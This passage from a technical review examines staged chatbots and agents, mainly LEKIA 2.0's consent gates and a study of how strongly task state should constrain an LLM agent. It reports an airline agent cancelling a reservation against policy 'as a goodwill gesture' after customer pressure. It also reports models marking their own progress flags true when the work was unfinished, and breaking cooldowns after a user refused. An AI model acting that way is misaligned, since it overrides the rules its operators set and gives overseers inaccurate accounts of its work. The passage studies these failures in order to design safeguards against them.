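In the sales calls, the reader that wrote only a few fields did better than the one that had to fill in a long list. The two setups also differed in who chose the stage and how the program updated the prompt, so the comparison does not prove that the number of fields made the difference. But tests on other material also suggest that long forms are hard to fill in correctly. In one domain of *ExtractBench* (2026), which tests data extraction from PDF documents, 90% of the outputs had a valid format but only 12.5% passed the content test. *SO-Bench* (2025), which uses images, found that all models filled in fields less accurately when the required format was more deeply nested.

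The shortest form has one field. *Simulating Couple Conflict* (2026) describes a training simulator for couple therapists in which a model reads the conversation and returns only the name of the current stage, such as Escalation or De-Escalation. The prompt defines each stage and lists the signs that it has ended. This is quick and simple, but the answer does not show how the model interpreted the user's message. Code can check whether the named stage may follow the previous one, but not whether the exit condition was met.

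A compromise is to ask only for the fields the current stage's exit condition needs. In its Attempt stage, the algebra tutor needs only one field, which records whether the student has written a step. Code still decides when to change stages, and a designer can see which value led to the change.

The component that reads the user's message doesn't have to be a generative model. In *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026) studied requests that a smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people had failed to understand. They trained a simple classifier on embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning, to sort these requests among 18 functions and two error labels. The classifier's F1 score was 0.81, compared with 0.73 for the best of three small language models, and it took about 40 milliseconds instead of more than 200. However,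 it needs labelled examples, and the researchers did not test large models.

Zhang and colleagues also use small specialised models to read the client's replies in their counselling system. One measures how similar a reply is to a description of the stage's goal. But "I don't know how I feel" is similar to the goal of a mood check without meeting it, so a second model estimates whether the reply implies that the goal has been met. In tests with the settings they chose, 39% of stage changes still happened because the stage had reached its turn limit. The limit keeps a missed signal from stalling the conversation indefinitely but, like a timer, it also moves clients on even if they are not ready.

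### Asking the user

When a reading of the message is uncertain, the system can ask the user. Dey and colleagues added a classifier to their Llama model that estimates, for each field, the probability that the user has mentioned it. The model may have invented a field if it fills it in despite a very low probability, or missed one if it leaves it out despite a high probability. The system then asks the user to confirm or reject the suspected error.

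With GPT-4o mini playing the user, these questions raised the share of turns with a fully correct state from 67.1% to 70.8%. Automatic correction without any questions raised it to 70.5%, so most of the gain in this test came from detecting the likely errors. Even with the questions, about 29% of turns still contained a mistake. A real user might correct errors more reliably than the simulated one, but might also find repeated questions tiresome. At the chosen threshold, the classifier flagged possible missing fields on about 7.5% of turns, so the questions need not be frequent.

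Asking the user before changing the stored state is safer than repairing it afterwards. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) finds that models often settle on an interpretation too early and keep parts of it after the user has corrected them. In its example, a user explains that a text is meant for an engineering review of why a software release failed. The assistant adds the causes of the failure to its existing draft instead of discarding the interpretation behind the draft. Explicitly rolling back the old interpretation reduced this carry-over.

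How sure the reader should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Schneider and colleagues point out that an unnecessary question adds one turn, while a wrong guess can trigger an action the user did not want. A sales agent could reasonably ask "Shall I book Thursday at ten?" before it records a meeting, because a yes or no is easier to read than a vague agreement. Confirming every change of topic this way would be tedious.

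### Giving errors their own states

A state machine also needs a rule for messages the reader cannot interpret. In the three-stage counselling example, "anything else" left the stage unchanged. That is a safe default for a single message, but it treats a cough, a question and an attempt to leave alike.

Schneider and colleagues found that the smartwatch assistant failed to interpret 6–7% of all requests. Of 3,030 distinct failures, 71% were background speech or accidental activations, which the assistant should have met with silence. Another 24% were clear requests for something it could do, which it should have carried out. In 3% of cases the request was clear but the assistant could not fulfil it and should have explained that, and in 2% the request was ambiguous and the assistant should have asked a question. A generic "Sorry, I didn't understand" would have suited very few of these messages.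 The proportions would be different in a typed conversation, and the study excluded replies given in the middle of a dialogue.

The formal definition of Shaposhnikov and colleagues' medical intake system includes a default state and a maximum number of attempts, so the system cannot repeat the same question forever. *Hybrid LLM-Embedded Dialogue Agents for Learner Reflection* (2026) describes a system for pupils that uses a separate prompt when a reply lacks the requested information. This prompt instructs the model to write one encouraging follow-up question that asks only for what is missing, and not to let the user steer the conversation away "under any circumstance".

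Such strictness keeps a pupil on the task, but it would be dangerous in a conversation that the user is entitled to end. If the reader classifies "I'd rather stop here" as a reply with missing information, the system will ask its question again. A separate check for refusals and goodbyes, run before the stage's own rules, would reduce that risk. Wanjiku and colleagues recommend a similar check for customers outside the product's market, using a small classifier that, unlike a keyword filter, can tell "a small business" from "not a small business".

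## Gating the next stage on progress and consent

A user may want to keep talking without moving to the next step, such as a client who is glad to discuss a bad week but doesn't want to start an exercise. *From Stateless to Situated* (Zhao, Clover and Li, 2026) describes LEKIA 2.0, an emotional-support chatbot that may enter the next stage only when it has finished the work of the current one and the user seems willing to go on. Code checks this condition, called a gate, before the stage can change. The earlier version described in *LEKIA* (Zhao and Hu, 2025) had no state machine and gave the model experts' principles, example replies and guidelines at the start of a session.

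### What the system records

LEKIA 2.0 keeps two kinds of information outside the model that writes the replies. The first, the narrative state, records the main events, the central conflict and the positions the user has taken. It includes individual claims, such as "her manager criticised her in public", each marked as valid, denied or in conflict. When claims conflict, the user's latest explicit statement overrides earlier inferences. This rule protects against the outdated records that Zhu and Yuan found harmful, provided the state reader detects the new statement.

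The process evidence tracks progress through the therapy by listing the user's automatic thoughts (quick, unexamined judgements such as "I always ruin things"), signs of distorted thinking, and signs that the user has begun to see a pattern. A model call fills in both records as a structured form.

The stages follow the structure of a CBT session:

| Stage | Work to complete |
|---|---|
| Assessment | Understand the user's situation, feelings and central conflict |
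| Education | Point out a pattern in the user's thinking and give concrete guidance |
| Intervention | Agree on something to practise, then rehearse it and reflect on it |
| Homework | Agree on a concrete plan for continuing alone |

Within a stage, completion flags record which parts of the work are done. The Education stage, for example, has `pattern_pointed` and `advice_given`. The flags are meant to prevent what Zhao and colleagues call false advancement, in which a reply sounds like progress although the work is unfinished. If the model writes "Now that we understand this, let's try something new" before it has given any advice, `advice_given` should still be false, so the stage cannot change.

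The flags are less independent of the model than this suggests. In the Education stage, the model that writes the reply also fills in a true-or-false field for whether it has just pointed out a pattern. That value is the model's own assessment of its work, so a model that only hinted at a pattern could still mark the field true. Zhao and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they contrast the flags with a model's "self-assessed output". The external record does add persistence, because the model has to fill in a specific field and the program stores the value.

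### Two gates and a cooldown

The rule gate checks whether the work of the stage is done, using the flags and the process evidence. If it is, the system may make a low-pressure offer to move on. The user gate then checks whether the user's latest message shows willingness. If the user refuses, hesitates or changes the subject, the stage stays the same and a cooldown of three turns begins, during which the system may not repeat its offer. In simplified form, the rules are:

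```
if cooldown > 0:
    stay in the stage and make no offer
    cooldown = cooldown - 1
elif the stage's work is unfinished:      # rule gate
    stay in the stage and continue the work
elif no offer is pending:
    offer to move on
elif the user seems willing:              # user gate
    move to the next stage
else:
    withdraw the offer
    cooldown = 3
```

Suppose a student who failed an exam is in the Education stage. The chatbot has pointed out that the student treats one bad result as proof of being stupid, and has suggested writing down evidence for and against that belief. Both flags are true, so the chatbot asks whether the student would like to practise this together. The student says it all feels like too much. The chatbot drops the idea and talks about whatever the student brings up for the next three turns. It then checks the updated record and may ask again if the conditions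 still hold.

A system that checked only progress would start the exercise as soon as the advice was complete, even if the student was unwilling, while one that checked only willingness could start it before the student had heard the advice.

Counting hesitation and changes of subject as refusals makes the system cautious, but it also means that a user who hesitates briefly and then feels ready has to wait. Zhao and colleagues tested only the three-turn cooldown, so their results don't show whether two turns or ten would work better.

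### Updating the record in the background

Filling in the full record before every reply made each turn take about 18 seconds, so Zhao and colleagues moved this work to the background. Each reply uses recent messages and the summary stored after the previous turn, while another process updates the record for later turns. They say this greatly reduces the delay but do not report the new response time.

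They justify the delay by arguing that a person's psychological state and resistance usually change gradually. That is reasonable for the narrative state, where one missing turn seldom matters. A refusal can be sudden, but the user gate reads the latest message, so it does not have to wait for the background update. The delay mostly affects the rule gate, where it usually makes an offer come a turn late. It is more serious for sudden news, such as a first mention of self-harm. The news would appear in the recent messages given to the model, but any rule that depended on the stored record would act too late.

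An earlier sleep coach from Google DeepMind illustrates the problem. *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić, 2024) describes a system in which a fast model, the Talker, writes the replies. A slower model, the Reasoner, works out whether the conversation is in the understanding, goal-setting or planning phase, and looks up resources. In one example, the user asked for a plan to deal with noise and light in the bedroom. The stored phase was still "understanding", so the Talker improvised a plan without resources. The user then asked for a more step-by-step plan with resources.

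Christakopoulou and colleagues handle such "snap judgements" by making the Talker wait for the Reasoner whenever the stored phase is planning. But when the user first asks for a plan, the stored phase may still be the old one, so the Talker would reply without waiting on the turn where waiting matters most. Waiting at LEKIA's gates would be better. The system could delay its reply only when it is about to make an offer or change stage, and answer quickly otherwise.

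### Results from 300 conversations

For their main test, Zhao and colleagues expanded ESConv, a public collection of emotional-support conversations, into 1,300 cases covering 11 kinds of distress. Qwen-Plus played the user and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the replies in all three systems. The simulated user saw only the replies, not the stages, flags or gates. The test is better in this respect than Zhang and colleagues' comparison, in which the simulated clients knew the current stage.

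The first system had a single prompt. The second had stage prompts, with the gates and the cooldown written as instructions, but it stored no record of progress. The third was LEKIA 2.0. An LLM judge decided whether each conversation had completed the work of each stage, and the table shows the share that did.

| System | Assessment | Education | Intervention | Homework | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
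| Single prompt | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Stage prompts | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| LEKIA 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.895 |

The paper reports LEKIA's lead as about 31% over the single prompt and 25% over the stage prompts, but these are percentage points. Every system completed Assessment every time, so that stage doesn't help compare them. Without it, the means are 0.45 for the single prompt, 0.52 for the stage prompts and 0.86 for LEKIA.

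The comparison with the single prompt is unfair because that prompt did not set out the stages, as a true prompt-only design would. The paper also uses the same definitions for the work LEKIA must complete and the judge's scores, so LEKIA was built to do what the judge counted, while the single-prompt system only had to be supportive. Its low scores show that a model seldom follows a procedure it has not received, but not that it would fail to follow the procedure if the prompt contained it. Zhang and colleagues did put the full protocol in the prompt and still found a large gap, although their test favoured the controller in other ways.

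The stage prompts are a closer comparison, but LEKIA differed from them by having the narrative state, the process evidence, the completion flags and transitions controlled by code. Zhao and colleagues did not test a version with one of these parts removed, so the lead of 0.25 is a result for the whole system and does not show whether the flags alone would have been enough.

The researchers kept 300 "complete, high-quality" conversations but do not say how they chose them. If they discarded conversations in which the simulated user gave up, they lost some of the best evidence about pressure and consent.

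### Stages completed out of order

The scores record whether a conversation completed each stage's work, regardless of order. With the single prompt, 71% of conversations completed Intervention but only 44% completed Education, so at least 27% must have completed Intervention without completing Education, which should come first. Under LEKIA's rules this is stage drift, yet it raises the single prompt's Intervention score.

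LEKIA's results contain a smaller anomaly of the same kind, which is clearer in the breakdown by problem. Each cell lists the figures for the single prompt, the stage prompts and LEKIA, in that order.

| Problem | Intervention | Homework |
|---|---|---|
| School bullying | 0.65 / 0.41 / 0.91 | 0.51 / 0.40 / 0.76 |
| Job crisis | 0.78 / 0.56 / 0.83 | 0.44 / 0.40 / 0.88 |
| Breakup | 0.72 / 0.57 / 0.70 | 0.61 / 0.38 / 0.90 |
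| Conflict with a friend | 0.67 / 0.39 / 0.78 | 0.58 / 0.25 / 0.94 |
| Academic pressure | 0.67 / 0.65 / 0.75 | 0.32 / 0.33 / 0.87 |
| Depression | 0.70 / 0.30 / 0.77 | 0.45 / 0.50 / 0.83 |
| Sleep problems | 0.80 / 0.56 / 0.89 | 0.46 / 0.60 / 1.00 |

In conversations about a breakup, LEKIA completed Homework in 90% of cases and Intervention in 70%. If both rates refer to the same conversations, at least a fifth of them reached an agreed plan without a completed exercise, which the rule gate should have prevented. Perhaps the model marked the exercise as finished when the judge did not, which would show the weakness of self-reported flags. Or the user and the chatbot may have agreed on a plan while the stored stage was still Intervention.

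The breakdown also contradicts one of the headline figures. The single prompt's overall Homework score is 0.21, but it scored at least 0.32 on every problem in the table. The table omits only four problems, each with fewer than 20 conversations. Assuming 300 conversations per system, the overall score would be at least about 0.31 even if the single prompt had failed in all of those. The other overall scores for Education, Intervention and Homework lie within the range of their groups' scores, so the error probably affects only the single prompt's Homework results.

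If the true score were near 0.48, the plain average of the seven groups, the correction would raise the single prompt's mean from 0.59 to 0.66, slightly ahead of the stage prompts. LEKIA would still rank first, but its lead over the single prompt would shrink from 0.31 to 0.24.

The judge appears fairly reliable. A computer scientist and an expert in psychology and neuroscience independently scored 50 samples from the main experiment. Zhao and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.81 between the judge and the computer scientist, 0.72 between the judge and the psychology and neuroscience expert, and 0.73 between the two people. The judge therefore seems to recognise an event such as an agreed plan about as well as a person can. The study did not measure whether the user was better off for having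 made the plan.

Another counselling experiment shows how much measuring a system by its own stages can exaggerate its advantage. Besides the confrontational counsellor described earlier, *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* tested two competent ones. Both had the same basic prompt, but one also received a set of strategies to choose from and the simulator's own signals about the state of the conversation. With clients who enforced the order of the stages, the prompt-only counsellor reached the final goal in 23% of conversations, and the counsellor with the signals and strategies reached it in 99%.

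An LLM also rated the same conversations for general counselling quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and the gap was much smaller, at 3.81 and 4.37. With ordinary simulated clients, the prompt-only counsellor scored higher, at 4.70 compared with 4.44. LEKIA's advantage was less direct because it had no access to its simulated user's internal state. But its evaluation has no comparable outside measure, and the 0.895 figure could also exaggerate how much better the support was.

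### Is partial control worse than none?

The stage prompts did worse than the single prompt on Intervention, by 0.51 to 0.71. With 300 conversations per system, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues conclude that "partial control is worse than no control".

They attribute the result to two problems. First, a stage prompt tells the model to run an exercise, but nothing outside the model records whether the exercise is finished. The model introduces an exercise or invites the user to reflect, treats that as progress, and never completes the rehearsal. Second, the cooldown instruction makes this worse because the prompt now tells the model both to conduct the exercise and to hold back. A model with a single prompt has no such conflict and continues in the direction the conversation is already going.

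This is plausible, and it fits the evidence that models often infer where the conversation stands from their own earlier replies. But the researchers did not test stage prompts without the cooldown, or with completion flags added, so they cannot separate the two causes. The turn limit, which was the same for all systems, may also have contributed. The stage prompts completed Education far more often than the single prompt did, which may have left fewer turns for the exercise. The limit cannot be the whole explanation, though, since LEKIA completed more of both stages within it.

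The single prompt's lead also depends on giving credit for skipped stages. If a conversation had to complete both Education and Intervention to count, the single prompt could score at most 0.44 and the stage prompts could score from 0.21 to 0.51, so either system might be ahead.

The study's own results don't fully support the claim as a general rule. The stage prompts did better than the single prompt on Education, and they respected refusals somewhat more often in the test described below. Results from other experiments are also mixed. Partial control did well in the sales calls, where a model chose the stage, and in Luo and colleagues' tests it helped one model much more than the other. The evidence better supports a narrower lesson, that a prompt assigning the model a stage should come with some record of what the model has already done in it.

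### Refusals from resistant users

Zhao and colleagues also ran the three systems on 50 cases they had selected for extreme resistance. They measured how often a system respected a refusal or hesitation in its next reply, how often it repeated its offer during the cooldown, and how often it eventually made the offer again.

| Measure | Single prompt | Stage prompts | LEKIA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
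| Respected the refusal at once | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Broke the cooldown | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Eventually offered again | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The immediate response is the most informative measure, because any decent counsellor should respect a refusal, whatever procedure they follow. LEKIA respected the refusal in 42 of 50 cases, compared with 21 for the stage prompts and 15 for the single prompt, which is a large difference even with so few cases.

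In LEKIA, code enforces the cooldown, so the cooldown score of zero mainly confirms that the code works. The score is still somewhat informative because a model can slip an offer into its wording while the stored stage stays the same, and the judge found no case of this. Zero cases in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The single prompt did not state a cooldown for the model to obey.

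Although the stage prompts included the cooldown, the model broke it more often with them than with the single prompt, in 24 cases compared with 14. This is the other main evidence for the view that partial control does harm. But the difference of ten cases is close to what chance could produce, and the model repeated offers much more often in general with the stage prompts. If an offer during the cooldown also counts as an eventual re-offer, 14 of the 15 repeat offers with the single prompt came too early, compared with 24 of the 40 with the stage prompts. By that measure, a larger share of the repeat offers with the stage prompts came after the cooldown.

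Zhao and colleagues treat LEKIA's re-offer rate of 0.66 as a success, because a supportive system should not give up on the treatment after one refusal. That makes sense when a user means "not now", but asking again four turns later is at best polite persistence if the user means "no". The cooldown treats both answers the same. A designer could store them separately, so that the system waits briefly after hesitation but makes no further offer after a clear refusal unless the user raises the subject.

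### What a consent gate can guarantee

Zhao and colleagues argue that LEKIA cannot advance to the next stage against a person's will because consent is part of its structure, whereas in most chatbots, respect for consent depends only on training.

The eight cases in which LEKIA did not immediately respect a refusal show the limits of this claim. The code guarantees only that the stored stage does not change unless the user gate reports willingness. The gate may have misread the refusals, or the model's wording may have pressured the user while the stage stayed the same. The paper does not report which happened.

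A coded condition still has practical advantages over an instruction. It applies the same way at turn 5 and turn 50. It also leaves a record of when the system asked for consent, how it interpreted the answer and what it did next, so a reviewer can find misread refusals and correct the step that interprets answers.

### Simulated users and real ones

Qwen-Plus simulated the users in these tests, so the results depend on how realistically it refuses, hesitates and agrees. The researchers had people play the users in an early trial but found this too expensive at scale.

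Simulated clients tend to be too agreeable. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Compliance* that a widely used client simulator cooperated in 88% of its reactions. Instructing a simulator to be unreceptive lowered cooperation to 62%, but the refusals became repetitive. A model they trained on conversations with realistic resistance cooperated at a similar rate, 61%, but experts rated its behaviour as more realistic than the instructed simulator's, at 2.39 out of 3 compared with 2.01.

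*When Clients Stop Following* (Qin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated clients often give up their resistance after a few turns, which looks like therapeutic progress. Qin and colleagues also tested 19 counsellor models with a simulator designed to resist. General-purpose models got the highest scores from an LLM judge while retreating to safe moves, mainly asking for information and explaining psychology. Qin and colleagues read this as avoidance, although a counsellor who provokes less resistance may simply be better. LEKIA's judge looks for specific events, so fluent writing should sway it less. But a system completes the Education stage by explaining a pattern and giving advice, and it can do both without dealing with the user's resistance.

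The best comparison of simulated users with real ones comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people carried out 165 tasks with the same agent that 31 simulators had used. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. About 29% of the people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from a simulator based on GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to clinical conversations, but the difference in length matters for the user gate because a simulated user may decline an exercise in a full, clear sentence, while a real one may write "ok" or "I guess", which could mean either consent or resignation.

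Agreeable users also make a pushy system look better, because they go along with it even when it ignores whether they are ready, so they do not necessarily favour LEKIA. In the motivational-interviewing experiment with ordinary simulated clients, the prompt-only counsellor scored 94% on the final goal and the one with state signals scored 100%. The gap was much larger with stricter clients. LEKIA's advantage could therefore be larger with real users than in the main test, or smaller if the user gate often misreads short replies.

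## Showing, instructing or enforcing the state

LEKIA 2.0's results don't show how much its record, its instructions and its gates each contributed. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, by Chenyu Zhang, Wonbin Kweon and Jiawei Han, separates the three by keeping the model, rules and requests the same and varying only how strongly the task state influences the agent.

The tests covered the steps of a work project, such as sending a request for quotes, not the stages of a conversation. A program can record exactly when such a step is done, but it can only estimate when a client has explained a belief. The results therefore apply only partly to conversation stages.

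### A project with traps

In the main test, the user gives the model a purchase plan with 5 to 18 steps, some of which depend on others. Each step is in one of four states: to do, blocked (a prerequisite is missing), done or cancelled. When the user asks for a step, the model should carry it out once if it is still to do and decline if it is blocked or cancelled. It should repeat a step that is already done only if the user explicitly orders a redo.

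Each test conversation, or episode, has 44 turns. The user asks for steps out of order and, midway through, cancels one step and changes the prerequisites of others. Six requests test whether the model tracks the current state. In two, the user asks for a blocked step. In another two, the user mentions a finished step as if it were new. In the last two, the user asks about the cancelled step once and tells the model to redo a finished step once.

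To carry out a step, the model writes a line containing the step's code from the plan and the work order number from the user's latest message. A program compares this line with the expected one, so scoring needs no LLM judge. An episode counts as a success only if the model makes no mistakes.

Zhang, Kweon and Han compared four conditions. In the transcript condition, the model had only the plan and the conversation. In the checklist condition, it also received an accurate list of every step's status with each message. In the instruction condition, a separate model call identified which step the user meant, a state machine looked up that step's status, and the program added a one-line instruction for the model. In the enforcement condition, the program added the same instruction and also blocked the recording of any step that the state did not allow.

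The checklist had the advantage of always being correct, because it came from the program that generated the episode. In the instruction and enforcement conditions, the model had built the state machine from the plan and could have made mistakes.

### One trap turn

In one episode, the model obtained an insurance certificate for a delivery at turn 15 and recorded it under work order 1941. At turn 20, the user asked it to sort out the delivery insurance and gave a new work order number, 7375, but did not ask it to redo the work. The model should have confirmed that the certificate was already there.

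| Condition | What the program added | Qwen3-235B's reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Nothing | A new line for work order 7375 | Repeated a finished step |
| Checklist | The full list, with this step marked DONE | "already marked DONE in the checklist, but we proceed", then a new line | Repeated a finished step |
| Instruction | A line stating that the step was done and not to redo it | "No further action is required" | Correct |
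| Enforcement | The same line, plus a check by code | The old line for work order 1941, marked as previously recorded | Correct |

In this case, the instruction alone was enough to prevent the model from repeating a completed step. With the checklist, the model identified the step as done but repeated it anyway. In the enforcement condition, the code could not block the repetition, because repeating an old line records no new work.

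### Results

The table shows the percentage of ten-step episodes completed without errors, out of 128 episodes per condition. Qwen3-235B is a large open-weight model and Qwen3.6-35B a smaller one. "With reasoning" means the model reasoned before each reply.

| Condition | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Checklist | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
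| Instruction | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Enforcement | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Small error rates per turn again added up over an episode. With only the transcript and no reasoning, the large model handled 91% of the scored turns correctly, but each episode had 16 scored turns, and only 38% of episodes were error-free.

The scoring exaggerated some of the gaps because it counted a step as carried out whenever the step's code and the current work order number appeared together, even in a refusal. When the researchers excluded such mentions, the large model's scores without reasoning were 0.50 with the transcript, 0.79 with the checklist, 0.90 with instructions and 0.98 with enforcement. Among neighbouring conditions, only the difference between transcript and checklist remained statistically significant.

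A version with software tools avoids this problem, because a tool either runs or it doesn't. Over 50 episodes per condition, the large model scored 0.34 with the transcript, 0.62 with the checklist, 0.96 with instructions and 0.98 with enforcement, and the gate never blocked anything. The smaller model scored 0.52, 0.58, 0.88 and 0.88 in the same order. The gain from telling the model what the state implies, instead of only showing it the state, is therefore well supported, but the further gain from enforcement is less certain.

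A high enforcement score is also weak evidence of the model's own ability. Zhang, Kweon and Han calculated that a program that tried to carry out every request and tracked nothing would score 0.99 behind the same gate.

In an earlier version of the test, the checklist used 34% more tokens than the transcript alone at ten steps, because every copy of the list stayed in the conversation. The stronger couplings, instructions and enforcement, used no more tokens than the transcript alone, even counting the extra call that identified the step, because the model's replies were shorter.

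### Reasoning and a missing rule

Reasoning raised the large model's score with the transcript from 0.38 to 0.80, and neighbouring conditions then did not differ significantly at ten steps. At 15 steps, the model scored 0.63 with the transcript, 0.88 with the checklist, 0.95 with instructions and 0.93 with enforcement. The checklist of the current state still helped, but refusing actions added no measurable benefit.

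Reasoning worked best when the plan stated the rule that each step should happen once. The first version of the plan left this rule out, and the large model scored just 0.29 from the transcript even with reasoning. The researchers then added a sentence stating the rule and tested its effect on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, using the same requests with and without it. With reasoning and only the transcript, DeepSeek's error-free episodes rose from 16 to 32 out of 32. Without reasoning, they rose from 4 to 11.

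A perfect score in 32 episodes is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%. Still, a strong reasoning model can evidently keep track of about a dozen steps over 44 turns without a stored state. As in the *FASTRIC* experiment, a low score may reflect a missing rule, so a designer who sees a model lose track of its stage should first check whether the prompt contains the rule the model broke.

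### What limits each condition

The checklist's weakness is that the model may not use it. To find out why, the researchers replayed 248 turns at which the user had mentioned a finished step, changing one thing at a time. With the original transcript, the large model repeated the step in 21% of replies. Adding the checklist lowered this to 10%, and adding an instruction not to redo the step lowered it to 1%. Deleting the model's earlier reply recording the step raised the rate to 79%.

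The model thus relied heavily on its own earlier record. In most of the repeats, it never mentioned that the step was finished. It checked that the prerequisites were complete and went ahead. A counselling model could make a similar mistake by checking whether a client is ready for an exercise but not whether they have already done it.

Instructions work only if the model obeys them. In 15-step episodes under the first version of the plan, the smaller Qwen model obeyed 85% of the instructions not to carry out a step, the larger one 95%, and DeepSeek all 180. Position also mattered. Moving the same line from the user's message to the system prompt lowered the large model's score at ten steps from 0.84 to 0.39. A stage prompt usually sits in the system prompt, so repeating its most important line next to the user's latest message may help.

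Enforcement depends on the stored state being correct. The researchers tested this by introducing random errors into the state, using 15 steps and the first version of the plan. An average of 0.8 errors per episode lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.72, about two errors lowered it to 0.41, and 6.5 lowered it to 0.06. The same model had scored 0.34 from the transcript alone, so about two errors in a 44-turn conversation removed most of the benefit of enforcement.

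When an episode contained a single error, wrongly marking a step as done ruined all 12 episodes where it occurred, because the model then declined to perform a step it still had to do for the user. Removing a prerequisite ruined none of 16. Most of the damage came from the model following a wrong instruction rather than from the gate blocking a correct action.

The program can repair many of these errors if it also keeps a log of what happened. At about two errors per episode, the errors changed a decision at 105 points. When the researchers recalculated the state from the log of completed steps, they got the right answer at 103 of those points. A program running a staged conversation could similarly log the events behind each transition, though a misread message would be wrong in the log too.

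### Reworded requests

The user's requests in the main test followed fixed templates, which made them easy to interpret. In a separate test with 64 episodes of 15 steps each, another model rephrased the requests. The table shows the share of error-free episodes.

| Condition | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Checklist | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Instruction | 0.92 | 0.58 |
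| Enforcement | 1.00 | 0.78 |

This system's state reader, the call that identified the step, was right every time with the original wording and 97.6% of the time with the new wording. Nearly all its mistakes came from matching one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition", to the wrong step. If the wrong step was already done, the program instructed the model not to redo it, the model followed that instruction, and the user never got the equipment order.

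The same model understood the phrase when it read the transcript directly. Reading each message in a separate call introduced an error absent from the prompt-only design, as it had in the sales calls when customers agreed to a meeting. Enforcement still scored highest, but misreading 2.4% of messages had lowered its score by 22 points. Clients and pupils vary their wording far more than this test did.

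The gate also could not determine which step the user wanted. In 32 of 111 cases where a request could refer to either of two available steps, the model with enforcement picked a step when it should have asked the user. It did so about as often with the transcript alone. The gate allowed these choices because both steps were permitted. Zhang, Kweon and Han recommend that the system show which step it has identified, and ask the user if it cannot identify one.

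### A record the model writes itself

In another condition, the model kept its own record of finished and cancelled steps, and the program returned this record with each message without checking it. The large model scored 0.70 with ten steps and 0.79 with 15, compared with 0.55 and 0.59 with the accurate checklist. The researchers suggest that a model is more likely to stick to a status it has written than one it has only read.

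That conclusion depends on the scoring. When codes mentioned in refusals did not count, the ledger scored 0.81 and 0.80 and the checklist 0.79 and 0.77. The safer conclusion is that the model's own ledger was about as good as an accurate list from outside. The ledger still worked much better than the list of rules that the small Llama model wrote for itself in Varshney and Yadav's test, though naming finished steps from a known plan is easier than writing such a list.

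A correct ledger did not guarantee correct behaviour. With ten steps, the model repeated a finished step at 26 of the turns designed to make it do so, and at 24 of those 26 its ledger already listed the step as done.

### Airline rules and a simulated week

The researchers then tried the gate on two benchmarks that others had built. In the airline tasks of τ²-bench, an agent handles simulated customers under a written policy. The booking software lets the agent break the policy's cancellation rules. The researchers had the model turn the policy into 16 rules that code could check against the customer's records. Qwen3-235B then attempted 50 tasks twice in each condition, always with the full policy in its prompt.

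| Condition | Tasks solved | Conversations with a wrong change | Changes that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0.39 | 54% | 26 |
| Relevant state shown | 0.52 | 38% | 4 |
| Warning, but a repeated call goes through | 0.49 | 44% | 8 |
| Enforcement | 0.54 | 35% | 0 |

Enforcement clearly beat no checks, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.04 to 0.26. The number of tasks solved was similar under all three kinds of check, but only enforcement prevented every change that broke a rule. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) also found in *Reason Less, Verify More* that simple rule checks before each change fixed some of the failures on these tasks.

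A user's pressure can defeat an instruction. The program issued 30 warnings, and the model repeated the identical call nine times, usually because the simulated customer insisted. In one case, it accepted that the reservation did not qualify, but cancelled it "as a goodwill gesture" because the customer claimed that a colleague had promised this. In *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), models repeated a blocked call much less often, at most 4.08% of the time for any type of rule. The airline warning had told the model that a repeated call would go through, which probably explains part of the difference. A warning alone is therefore a weak safeguard for boundaries that a user is likely to test, such as a tutor withholding a solution.

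The same gate barely helped Qwen3.6-35B, which solved 73% of tasks without it and 75.5% with it. Enforcement can help only when a model attempts something the stored state forbids, and just 3.5% of this model's conversations contained a violation the rules could catch, compared with 24% for the larger model. Qwen3.6-35B's mistakes were mostly wrong details in permitted actions, such as the wrong flight.

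Enforcement harmed performance on the other benchmark. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) simulates a week in which an agent goes about everyday activities and has to notice when a planned task is due. The cue may be an event in the story, the time or a hidden change that the agent has to look up. The table shows F1 scores averaged over four runs of the same week.

| Condition | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
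|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ledger written by the model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Checklist | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Instruction | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Enforcement of the reader's judgement | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Enforcement of recorded status only | 0.72 | 0.66 |

A model call had to interpret the story to decide whether a task was due. With the smaller model, that call recognised only 37% of the due tasks, and the gate refused everything else. It blocked an average of 21.5 choices per run, of which 16.8 were correct. When the gate refused only tasks that the record listed as finished or cancelled, the score returned to 0.66. For the larger model, listing the pending tasks and their cues and letting it decide worked best.

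This test covers only one simulated week, so its evidence is limited, but it resembles a staged conversation more closely than the purchase project does. Deciding whether a client has explained a belief requires a judgement about free text, as does deciding whether a cue has occurred. Once the system has recognised a refusal, code can count the turns since then to check whether three have passed. A cautious design would enforce what code can count or look up, and show the model uncertain judgements without making them binding.

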